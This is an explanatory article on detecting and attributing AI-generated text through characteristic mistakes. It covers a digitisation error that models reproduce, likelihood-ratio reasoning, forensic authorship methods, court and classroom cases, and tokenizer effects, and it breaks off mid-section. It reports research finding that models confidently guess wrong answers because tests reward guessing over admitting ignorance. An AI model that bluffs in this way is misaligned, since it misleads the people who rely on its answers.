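# Error signatures as a basis for detecting and attributing AI-generated output

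## What an error signature is and when it identifies a source

An error signature is a kind of mistake, or a pattern of mistakes, that is much more common from one source than from others. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make some mistakes that people seldom make. Teachers, publishers and researchers have tried to use those mistakes to tell whether a machine produced a text, and sometimes which machine. The approach is appealing partly because it doesn't require the developer's cooperation, unlike watermarking, in which the developer deliberately puts a statistical pattern into generated text.

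One example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but does not refer to a real one. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column of print to "electron" in the other. The researchers then gave language models snippets of the old papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently supplied the phrase, and the error persisted in later models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce it. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

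The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The likely cause is a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. In a more recent paper, the phrase might come from a chatbot, the same mistranslation, or copying from an earlier paper. If it came from a chatbot, the phrase does little to identify which one, because models from rival companies make the same error.

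### How a language model writes, and how it goes wrong

A language model processes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or a few digits. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token from the ones before. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, but it still generates text this way. No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) points out that early mistakes can compound because each step builds on the model's earlier output.

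In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed how this training shapes errors. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the procedure is the same. In one failure, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A person who miscounts the letters gets gibberish, whereas GPT-4's wrong answer was a fluent English sentence.

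The same training explains why some mistakes are missing. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text, but no pattern lets them work out a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower limit for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training does not fix the problem because most tests of models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score.

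Plausible but false content that a model states as fact is usually called confabulation or hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all wrong. The false content may therefore be useless as a signature, since it changes from one attempt to the next. The kind of mistake does recur, with the model giving a precise, well-formed answer when it could have said "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that students also bluff in exams. They resist blaming these errors on token-by-token generation, because people also produce one word at a time.

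How far these errors differ from human ones is still disputed. In the essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people err at the edges of their knowledge, err more when tired, and often admit ignorance, while a model's errors can occur anywhere and are stated with full confidence. The measured results are less clear-cut. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 high-school exam answers with 224 answers that models wrote in the role of students. The models' errors fell into tight clusters of recurring types, while the students' errors were more scattered. The study used only 14 mathematics problems, so the evidence is thin, but it is compatible with the essay. A model's errors may occur on any topic and still take the few recurring forms that a signature requires.

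Other results are less encouraging. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors on puzzles about coloured grids. The classifiers' AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random AI item above a random human one, was 0.65 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models that solved the puzzles more accurately than people do, the classifiers did not reliably beat guessing. In everyday reasoning about cause and effect, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem caused errors in both people and models, and that different models failed on the same items, which makes the models harder to tell apart by their errors.

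Sometimes the error signature belongs to humans rather than models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a word-formation test in which human participants made typing errors and inserted stray words such as "more" or "yes". None of the models made these errors, although their other errors tended to mirror the human ones.

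### Mistakes and style, detection and attribution

An error signature differs from a style fingerprint, which is a model's habitual wording, structure and formatting. A style fingerprint can identify a model even when its output contains no mistakes. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite several studies that sort texts by model in this way, and Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes a classifier that distinguished computer programs written by GPT-4.1 from those written by GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. The advantage of a mistake is that a critic can point to it and explain what is wrong, though others may dispute the explanation. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on problems in published research, the publisher Elsevier at first defended "vegetative electron microscopy" as shorthand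 for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

Detection means deciding whether an AI or a person produced a text. Attribution means deciding which model, model family or version produced it. A mistake that every model makes and no person makes would show that a text was AI-generated, but not which model produced it. The boundary between AI and human text is also unclear. Geng and Poibeau observe that "LLM-generated text" covers paraphrase and translation as well as whole essays written from a short prompt, and that people edit the output or mix it with their own writing. A telling mistake in one paragraph is therefore evidence about how that paragraph was produced, but much weaker evidence about who came up with the ideas in the rest of the text.

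Investigators can also collect evidence passively or actively. Passive evidence comes from the finished text alone. For example, the Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million articles every week for known suspicious phrases, which now include "vegetative electron microscopy". In active probing, the investigator puts chosen questions to the suspected source, as Snoswell and colleagues did with their snippets. Probing can establish how readily a model makes a given mistake, but not that the model wrote a particular paper.

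### What one mistake is worth

Forensic scientists have a standard way to express the strength of evidence, and *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) applies it to disputed texts. Take two rival hypotheses, here that an AI produced the text and that a person did. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an AI produced the text, divided by its probability if a person did. A ratio above one favours AI, a ratio below one favours a person, and a ratio of exactly one is worthless. By Bayes' rule, the ratio multiplies the odds that held before anyone examined the text:

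posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With E for the evidence, the same rule in full is:

P(AI | E) / P(human | E) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(E | AI) / P(E | human)]

The prior odds depend on the base rate, the share of texts in the relevant population that are AI-generated. In court, the expert supplies only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury forms the prior odds from the other evidence in the case.

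Suppose, hypothetically, that an error appears in 5% of AI texts and 0.1% of human texts, so the likelihood ratio is 50. If AI wrote 10% of the essays in a large pile, the prior odds that it wrote a given essay are 1 to 9. Finding the error in that essay raises the odds to 50 to 9, or a probability of about 85%. Counting gives the same answer. In a pile of 10,000, the error would appear in 50 of the 1,000 AI essays and 9 of the 9,000 human essays, so AI wrote 50 of the 59 essays that contain it.

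The other 9 belong to innocent people. About 15% of the accusations are therefore false, even though the test wrongly flags only 0.1% of human texts (its false positive rate).

If the error is absent, the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 99.9%, or about 0.95, and the probability of AI authorship falls from 10% to about 9.6%. The error's absence is much weaker evidence than its presence because 95% of the AI texts in this example do not contain it either. The table gives the probability of AI authorship for the same invented error at three base rates.

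| Base rate | Error found | Error absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 85% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 98% | 49% |

The human rate matters just as much, and usually nobody has measured it. If people make the error in 1% of their texts instead of 0.1%, the ratio falls from 50 to 5, and the 85% in the middle row becomes 36%.

Several mistakes in one text can together be strong evidence. Two errors with a ratio of 50 each have a combined ratio of 2,500 if they are independent, meaning that, for a given source, one error doesn't make the other more likely. Mistakes are often not independent. For example, a wrong date early in an essay can lead a person or a model to make three more errors.

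### Four tests for a signature

A mistake has to pass four tests before it is much use for identifying a source. First, it must occur often in the source's output, because its frequency determines how many of the source's texts it can help detect. "Vegetative electron microscopy" was found in 22 papers, while the screener searches 130 million articles, so searching for the phrase will miss nearly everything a model has written.

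It must also be rare among people. This is where the Farsi dot does its damage, because it gives the phrase a human explanation, and one that applies to exactly the authors in whose papers the phrase first turned up. (For attribution the comparison is with other models, and the phrase does badly there too.)

Editing can also remove the evidence from a text. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher MDPI corrected one paper by changing a single word, which turned the phrase into "scanning electron microscopy". An author who knows which phrases investigators search for can do the same before submitting.

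Last, the mistake should persist across model versions. The phrase meets this condition fairly well, since it lasted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Many mistakes disappear sooner, so a signature measured on one version may be of little use for identifying the next, particularly as models make fewer errors overall.

### University "red flag" advice

Universities already use the idea informally. Montclair State University's *AI Writing Detection*, an undated advice page for instructors, explains that models produce plausible falsehoods and concludes that a submission with many factual errors, "or one or two very dramatic ones", is likely to be AI-generated.

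The explanation is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Students make factual errors too, and the advice gives no estimate of how often. A student who has skipped the reading will make many at once, which is the clustering that Schneier and Sanders regard as typical of people. "Likely" is also a claim about posterior odds, which nobody can calculate without a base rate. The advice is also dated, since it refers to GPT-3.5 and training data that stopped in 2021, although it includes the caveats that GPT-4 made fewer such errors and that web browsing would help.

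These omissions matter more when the advice is used in disciplinary cases. Cal State Fullerton has a checklist that includes false citations and errors in reasoning, and it refers to the standard of "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Meeting that standard requires posterior odds above one, which takes a likelihood ratio above 9 at a base rate of 10% and above 49 at a base rate of 2%. Invented references might reach these ratios, but errors of reasoning in undergraduate essays very probably fall far short.

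Some of the lists also count opposite signs as evidence of AI. Alliant International University lists spelling errors as a clue and, in the next line, writing that is "too perfect, with no typos or errors". But if AI texts are more likely than human texts to contain spelling errors, they must be less likely to be free of them. Both clues could work only if students typically made a few slips while AI made either many or none, and the list gives no evidence of that. Montclair's page lists both unusually correct grammar and factual errors, but these signs are compatible because a grammatically correct text can still get facts wrong.

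Students reason in the same contradictory way. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 74 surveys from high-school students and undergraduates in Vermont. More than 90% of respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some said errors were a sign of AI writing, others said a lack of errors was, and one student described AI writing as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. The survey did not test whether any of them were right.

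More careful guidance treats a mistake as a reason to look further. USC's *Academic Integrity & Generative AI* advises instructors to verify citations, ask students how they did the work, and remember that detection software produces false positives. The University of Rochester's *Addressing AI Misuse* lists fabricated sources alongside oddities in a document's revision history, such as an implausibly quick jump from rough draft to final version. A revision history is a different kind of evidence from the mistake itself, so it can help distinguish a chatbot's fabrication from a student's own error.

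## Mistakes as evidence in forensic authorship work

Scholars and examiners traced texts by their mistakes long before language models existed. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, and each introduced mistakes that the next usually copied. Textual critics, who reconstruct lost originals from surviving copies, use those mistakes to work out which manuscript descends from which. A correct reading that appears in two manuscripts is weak evidence of this, since both scribes could have taken it from any good copy. A peculiar mistake in both is much better evidence that one manuscript descends from the other, or that both descend from a lost one.

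One manuscript of the *Discourses* of Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher, is now in the Bodleian Library in Oxford and has a stain that makes several words on one page illegible. The other known manuscripts leave words out at the same place, so editors believe they all descend from the stained one.

In 1937 the classicist Paul Maas set out two conditions for treating a shared mistake as evidence that manuscripts are related. Two scribes must be unlikely to have made the mistake independently, and a later scribe must be unlikely to have noticed and corrected it. An error signature must likewise be rare among other sources and likely to survive editing. Many copying mistakes fail the first condition. For example, when a word occurs twice on a page, a scribe can easily skip from the first occurrence to the second, so two scribes working independently can omit the same lines.

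The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" can be treated like a scribe's mistake. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both produce it, which points to a common source, probably text in both models' training data. The shared mistake therefore doesn't show that one model derives from the other.

### Identical wrong answers in exams

Examiners who suspect copying reason in a similar way. Matching right answers may only mean that two students both know the subject, whereas matching wrong answers are more suspicious. In 1989 Bellezza and Bellezza proposed a way to put a number on the suspicion, which Thompson, in *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989): Error Similarity Analysis*, explains for users of an exam-analysis program called SIFT. Count the items that both students got wrong (N), and the items among those on which they chose the same wrong answer (k). Let p be the chance that two students who worked separately,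 and who both got an item wrong, chose the same wrong answer. The probability of k or more matches is then:

P(k or more) = Σ (j = k to N) C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j)

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N items match. In the original article's example, two students are both wrong on 20 items and match on 18. If p is 0.4, the sum has three terms:

- exactly 18 matches: 190 × 0.4^18 × 0.6^2, or 4.70 in a million
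- exactly 19 matches: 20 × 0.4^19 × 0.6, or 0.33 in a million
- all 20 matches: 0.4^20, or 0.01 in a million

The total, about 5 in a million, is the probability of so many matches if the students worked separately. It is not the probability that they are innocent, which also depends on how common copying is.

The result is very sensitive to p. If students who miss a four-option item pick at random among the three wrong options, p is 1/3, but real students find some wrong answers more tempting than others, which raises p. In Thompson's illustration, half the class gets an item right, and 30%, 15% and 5% choose the three wrong options. Among the students who got it wrong, those shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so two of them match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The last row of the table uses an invented figure for two students who share many misconceptions.

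| Chance of matching on each item | Chance of 18 or more matches in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.23 in a million |
| 0.40 | 5 in a million |
| 0.46 | 52 in a million |
| 0.70 | 3.5% |

The formula also assumes that the matches are independent of one another. Suppose the 20 items come in ten pairs, with each pair testing a single point, so that two students match on both items or on neither. The chance of matching on each item is still 0.4, but 18 matches now require only nine matching pairs, so the probability of 18 or more matches rises from 5 in a million to about 1 in 600.

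This has led to at least one false accusation. *Using Probability to Detect Cheating*, a textbook case study, tells of a husband and wife who took a three-day medical licensing exam. Observers saw them whispering, and their wrong answers matched very often. The licensing board put the odds of such a close match below 1 in 10,000 and invalidated both tests. At trial, the couple's statistician showed that their answers agreed no more in the session with the whispering than in the others. They had grown up and studied together in India, and some of their shared "wrong" answers would have been right there, for example on whether a set of symptoms suggested tuberculosis or a common cold. The board had assumed that people who get an item wrong are guessing. (The whispering was about their sick child.)

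Language models are in much the same position as the couple. Rival companies train their models on overlapping text, and the models often give the same wrong answers without one having copied the other.

The number of comparisons matters too. A class of 200 students contains 19,900 pairs. By default, SIFT flags any pair whose probability is below 0.001, so it would flag about 20 innocent pairs in that class if every pair shared enough errors to test. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of any false accusation in the class below 5%, the examiner needs a probability below about 2.5 in a million, so even 18 matches out of 20 would not be enough at p = 0.4. Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, used this correction with simulations and checked the method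 against seating plans. Seating is useful because it is separate from the answers, as a revision history is separate from the mistakes in an essay.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust such methods. Wesolowsky found opinions ranging from "strong reservations" to the view that they are one of the success stories of educational measurement. Bellezza and Bellezza's version has a poor reputation even among supporters. Thompson quotes a 1999 book by Cizek reporting that two comparisons found it the least effective of three indices for detecting copying. An earlier review faulted it for ignoring matching right answers and the popularity of particular wrong ones. SIFT can now account for popularity by estimating p from the class's actual answers.

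### Spelling and grammar errors as clues to an author

Mistakes are harder to use as evidence in prose than on a multiple-choice test. Each test question has three or four wrong answers, and the examiner can count how many students chose each one. Writers can make any number of different mistakes, and nobody has counted how often most of them occur.

Koppel and Schler (2003), in *Exploiting stylistic idiosyncrasies for authorship attribution*, tried to automate the counting. They used a spelling and grammar checker to find errors such as missing or added letters, and gave the frequency of each type to a classifier along with more ordinary features of style. In a 2007 talk, published as Koppel, Schler and Messeri's *Authorship Attribution in Law Enforcement Scenarios*, Koppel said that idiosyncrasies, a category that includes errors, are the best clue in unedited text such as email but "useless"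 in edited documents. This greatly limits where the method can be used, since most published text has been through an editor or a spelling checker.

Errors had their clearest success in identifying a writer's native language. In *Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors*, Koppel, Schler and Zigdon (2005) trained a classifier to do this from anonymous English texts. They used 258 learners' essays from each of five groups, native speakers of Russian, Czech, Bulgarian, Spanish and French, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. In the results presented in their talk, features of grammar and common function words such as "and" or "if" got 65% right, and adding idiosyncrasies raised the figure above 80%. Spanish speakers wrote "cuality" and "confortable" and left consonants single, as in "comit". Czech speakers doubled consonants, as in "remmit", and French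 speakers put an "o" where it didn't belong, as in "outhor". Brooke and Hirst (2012) note that the 2005 study also used short letter sequences and rare pairs of parts of speech, so errors were not the only addition to the classifier.

Errors like "confortable" identify a group of writers, but one such error is not enough to pick out an individual. These errors may be the closest human parallel to a language model's mistakes. Spanish speakers make the same error because they share a first language, much as models share errors because their developers trained them on similar text.

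The evidence is weaker for identifying individuals. In forensic stylistics, an examiner picks out "stylemarkers" in the disputed text and the suspects' known writings, such as habits of spelling, punctuation and grammar, and judges whether they match. *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification* (Chaski, 2013) describes a blind test of such markers that Chaski published in 2001. An intern chose four women aged about forty from a database of writing samples, typed up their texts to hide the handwriting, and picked one text as the disputed document. Chaski applied each technique to the known writings and then to the disputed one, ran a simple statistical test, and learned the true author only at the end. Most of the markers repeatedly failed to identify the right writer. Combined, they were right about 52% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing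 but would be alarming in a criminal trial.

Chaski says that Koppel and Schler's 2003 study confirmed that forensic stylistics is unreliable, which seems to conflict with Koppel's own enthusiasm for errors as evidence of authorship in email. The two views are compatible if the weakness is mostly in how examiners choose the markers. A classifier counts the same errors in every text, including those that point to the wrong suspect, while an examiner can decide after reading the texts which similarities are important. Chaski cites a case in which the parties hired five linguists to examine the same authorship question. All five used forensic stylistics, and each supported the side that had hired them.

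Chaski instead recommends her own method, SynAID, which hardly uses errors. It counts types of phrase and the grammatical positions of punctuation marks, on the theory that writers find sentence structure harder to imitate than spelling. She tested it on ten writers with roughly 2,000 words each, comparing them two at a time. Using three punctuation measures, the method was right 79.8% of the time, and adding phrase types and average word length raised this to 95%. The 95% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Chaski chose the features and settings through repeated trials on the same ten writers. It also can't be compared directly with the 52%, because it comes from choosing between two people, where guessing is right half the time. Still, Koppel and colleagues also report accuracy well above 90% for two candidates, given a few tens of documents of 500 words or more, and say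 that function words and parts of speech are generally enough. In human authorship work, errors seem to be a supplement to style, useful only when nobody has corrected the text.

### What courts ask for

*United States v. Van Wyk*, a federal criminal case in New Jersey, shows how a single error can mislead. James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent, compared disputed documents with the defendant's known writing. He presented the spelling "don;t", with a semicolon in place of the apostrophe, as a unique stylemarker. Chaski points out that it appeared only in typed documents, while the handwritten ones had "don't". On a typewriter the apostrophe needed the shift key, so the error was typical of novice typists. In 2000 the judge let Fitzgerald describe the similarities to the jury but did not let him say who had written the documents.

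The semicolon came from the equipment as much as from the person, which made it weak evidence against Van Wyk. In AI detection, though, an investigator wants to know what equipment produced the text, so such an error is useful. They still have to ask who else's equipment could have caused it.

American courts apply one of two main tests to scientific evidence. The older one, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), requires that specialists generally accept the method. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which federal courts and many states follow, the judge also considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what standards govern its use, and its known or potential error rate.

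Measuring a method's error rate requires texts whose author the tester already knows. Researchers should run the tests outside any lawsuit, when neither side has an interest in the result. Chaski dismisses long courtroom experience as a substitute, because it only shows that "a person has been hired a lot". Small errors can also accumulate before the comparison begins. Grammar-analysis software that works well on newspaper articles often fails on ungrammatical writing, and some programs correct spelling first, which removes misspellings that an error-based method would use as evidence.

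The test material has to resemble the case as well. Real disputes involve short, messy and unedited texts, often in different genres, and a method that works on novels may fail on a threatening note. An empirically tested protocol should also specify when the expert should decline to answer. Declining helped when Koppel and colleagues tried to match passages of 500 to 600 words to one of 10,000 bloggers. A simple comparison of texts was right only 36% of the time. When the system could return "I don't know", it named an author for 4,762 of 10,000 passages, and 84% of those attributions were correct. Results were worse with 200-word passages.

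The strength of a match also depends on the comparison population, the people who might otherwise have written the text. A match is stronger evidence when the shared feature is rare among them, and the denominator of a likelihood ratio measures how common it is. The linguist David Crystal raised this problem in a review of a leading textbook on forensic stylistics, which Chaski quotes. He complained that its author called a close match in swearing "extremely unlikely" to be coincidence without giving any figures on how often people use such words.

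Even a common error can be informative when there are few possible writers. In 1998 a Maryland court admitted evidence from Chaski about an anonymous document that only five engineers could have written. The writer had misused "a" and "the", a common error among people whose first language has no articles. Chaski's statistical analysis separated four of the engineers from the document, and the fifth was a native speaker of Gujarati, which has no articles. The error was useful corroboration because there were only five candidates, but it would not have narrowed the search much among everyone who writes English as a second language, since millions of them make it.

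A court's decision to admit a method does not prove that it works. Courts admitted Chaski's method without restriction in 1998, 2001 and 2008, but she notes that no opposing experts took part in those trials.

Most AI error signatures would have difficulty meeting these standards. To testify that a factual mistake shows AI use, an expert would need to know how often people make that mistake in the same kind of document. The expert would also need to have tested the inference on documents of that kind, using output from the models available when the disputed text was written. For most mistakes, neither the human error rate nor the test results are available.

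### Whether a model is an author

Wright describes authorship attribution as trying to identify who wrote a disputed text from features of its style, such as word frequencies and preferred sentence structures. Many linguists connect this with the idiolect, an individual's own variety of a language. A language model might seem unable to have one, since a user can ask the same model for a sonnet, a legal brief or a text message full of typing errors.

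Attributing a text to a human author requires only that one writer's texts differ less from each other than from the other candidates' texts. It doesn't require each person to have a uniquely identifiable idiolect, and Chaski says there is still no empirical method for showing that they do. A person's writing also varies with the occasion, and in one of Chaski's cases a known author had two distinct substyles. The solution was to test the known writings for consistency before comparing them with anything else.

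An investigator can do the same with a model by collecting its output under many prompts and checking which mistakes persist. If a mistake appears only when the prompt asks for a casual tone, it won't help identify the source of a formal essay. A model can produce thousands of samples on any subject for as long as its developer keeps it available, which makes collecting them easier than with a human suspect. Chaski mentions, for example, that a dead person cannot supply more writing samples.

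Versions are more troublesome because a developer can replace a model overnight and keep the same product name, whereas a person's habits usually change gradually. Mikros describes a classifier that reliably told GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's, which suggests that two versions can differ as much as two writers do. It would be safer to treat each version as a separate candidate and "ChatGPT" as the name of a family. Examiners would then need to revalidate an error rate measured on last year's version before relying on it for this year's.

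Attributing a text to a model establishes less about responsibility than attributing it to a person. If an expert shows that a particular person wrote a threatening letter, that largely settles who is to blame for it. Showing that a model generated a paragraph doesn't establish who asked for it, what they supplied or how much they changed. Millions of people use the same model, so its mistakes can't distinguish one user from another.

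### AI use in court filings

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes a study of complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, by researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and RegLab. A single AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of repeated boilerplate, so a detector has fewer features to use, and commercial detectors may have been trained on little legal text. The result illustrates Chaski's warning about unrepresentative test material. Such a detector has no usable error rate until someone has calibrated it on filings of known origin.

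To get such filings, the Stanford researchers used a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which records cases in which judges admonished or accused parties over fictitious citations. They treated those filings as certainly AI-assisted and combined them with control documents in a benchmark called PhantomDocket. They also developed ScoreMix, a method that estimates what share of filings resemble the ones with invented citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. On this measure, almost none of the Santa Clara complaints from 2022 showed signs of AI help with the writing, but over a third of those from 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) adds that the share was also more than a third in San Francisco, and that both figures exclude debt collection cases.

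This is an ingenious use of an error signature, because fictitious citations are too infrequent to find most AI-assisted filings directly but can supply reliable examples for training a detector on subtler signs. But these examples may not be representative. Lawyers and litigants who file invented cases did not check the output, and they may also have edited it less or used cheaper tools. A detector calibrated on their filings may miss people who use AI carefully, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers call their estimates conservative.

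A different method does not need known AI filings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal civil complaints for three features: uniform sentence length, words that AI text tends to overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It set its threshold using complaints from before AI tools were available. The share of flagged complaints rose by a net 9.8% afterwards, and by 13.9% among complaints that did not use a standard form. The paper calls its measure a proxy for "visible AI-consistent drafting" and does not aim to prove that individuals used AI.

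That restraint is necessary. Suppose a measure flags 5% of complaints from before ChatGPT and 15% of those written later. The increase is good evidence that something changed across the courts. But if people's own writing still triggers the measure as often as before, about a third of the flags on later complaints have nothing to do with AI, and the measure can't show which ones. *Pro Se Automation* also reports that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If those litigants write differently from lawyers, some of the change in style could come from who is filing. AI may well have caused the increase in filings too, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

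Lawyers have begun to use detector results against each other. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a voter-fraud prosecution in the Northern District of Texas. Government lawyers ran several defence filings through Pangram, a commercial detector, and submitted the results as exhibits. The results were mixed and did not show that AI had drafted the filings in full. The government argued that most of the unflagged text was quoted from evidence and case law, so people on the defence team had written "virtually nothing of substance". It said it should not have to respond in detail to such motions.

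The detector added little in this case, because some of the filings already stated that AI had helped to prepare portions of them, as a recent local rule required. The parties still disputed how much AI had written, but a detector's percentage is weak evidence of that without an error rate for legal briefs that mix quotation, human drafting and AI drafting. Judge Mark Pittman rebuked the defence for arguments "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence", but he also called them "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless", which a judge can determine by reading the arguments and checking the law. Two of the defence lawyers told Koebler that a health emergency was among the reasons they had turned to AI.

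### False accusations and second-language writers

Students usually have less protection than parties in court. In January 2026 a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding that a student, Orion Newby, had submitted a paper written entirely by AI, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a brief, machine-generated Chinese news item. The court reportedly held that the university had relied too heavily on a result from Turnitin's detector and had not given Newby a proper chance to appeal. Newby had submitted results from several other detectors that put the probability of AI at 0%, but those don't prove innocence either. When detectors disagree this completely about one essay, at least one is badly wrong, and a disciplinary panel can't tell which from the scores.

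People writing in a second language may face a greater risk. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to the use of Pangram on court filings partly because Stanford researchers found in 2023 that the detectors of the time disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, later built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Their detectors used measurements from an automatic essay-scoring program, including counts of grammar and usage errors. But the researchers developed them on a large and carefully chosen sample of essays from the same test. The result shows that the bias is avoidable when a detector is developed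 on writing from the right population, but not that a general-purpose detector is unbiased when an instructor applies it to coursework.

Error signatures should in principle lead to fewer false accusations against these writers than such detectors do. Models seldom write "confortable" or drop an article by accident, so a text full of these errors is more likely to be a person's own work. Writers lose this protection when they use a grammar checker, and an instructor who knows a student's usual English may then find the corrected essay suspicious because the errors are missing.

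Translation can also produce mistakes that look AI-generated. The Farsi explanation for "vegetative electron microscopy" applies to authors who wrote in Farsi and then translated their work. An editor who knew the phrase only as a chatbot error would suspect these authors first. An author may still have the Farsi draft, and comparing it with the English would be a far better test than the phrase alone.

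## Traces of tokens, characters and leftover markup

The misspelling "don;t" in the Van Wyk case came from a typewriter keyboard. A language model's comparable equipment includes its tokenizer, a fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it and joins the model's tokens back into text afterwards. Tokenizers differ between model families, so a mistake that comes from the tokenizer could in principle show which family produced a text. The chat software around a model is also equipment, and in practice it leaves clearer traces than the tokenizer, mostly when people paste its output somewhere else.

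### How a tokenizer cuts a word

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, describe byte-pair encoding, the method that most models use. The developer starts with single characters (strictly speaking bytes, the units in which computers store them) and a large sample of text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merges it into a new token, and repeats. Suppose a tiny sample contains "her" six times, "berry" four times, "merry" three times and "dry" twice. The first four merges are:

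| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 13 | er |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 7 | erry |
| 4 | h + er | 6 | her |

To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The word "ferry" starts as f, e, r, r, y. The first merge turns it into f, er, r, y; the second into f, er, ry; and the third into f, erry. The fourth doesn't apply, so "ferry" becomes two tokens. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, and many common words are a single token.

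The tokenizer then replaces each token with a number, and the model receives only the numbers. The number for "erry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn that from its training text, for example from passages that spell words out. This is why models that write fluent essays have sometimes miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

Zheng and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from the tokenizer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to count the most common letter in 1,001 strings that are normally single tokens. It got 66.5% right. When the researchers gave it each character as a separate token, it got 73.5% right. The same change raised its score from 49.7% to 57.4% on a task that involved listing words whose first letters spell a given string.

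The tokenizer therefore causes some of these errors, but the model still got more than a quarter of the counts wrong when it received the text as single characters. The gain from splitting the text may understate the tokenizer's effect, because single characters are unfamiliar input. On 20 ordinary benchmarks, the model kept only about 79% of its usual performance on text split this way.

Letter-counting errors make a poor signature because few texts require the writer to keep track of individual letters. The errors might appear in acrostics, anagrams or crossword clues, but people make mistakes in those too. A spell-checker wouldn't remove them, since every word is spelled correctly, and neither would pasting as plain text. A model can avoid most of them by spelling a word out letter by letter before counting, or by running a short program. In 2026 a wrong count is probably better evidence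 of a small model, or of one that answered without intermediate steps, than of AI in general.

Unusual tokens can also make a model misspell words. Zheng and colleagues gave text split into single-character tokens to base models, which have had only the first round of training. The replies contained garbled words such as "haviin" and "hoome". The researchers think the models understood the question but treated the odd tokens as misspellings and continued in the same style. Models further trained to follow instructions replied in normal English. Chatbot users are very unlikely to see such errors, because chatbots have had that training and their software splits words into tokens in the standard way.

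### Why finished text hides its tokens

The small vocabulary above allows five ways to cut "ferry":

- f, erry
- f, er, ry
- f, er, r, y
- f, e, r, ry
- f, e, r, r, y

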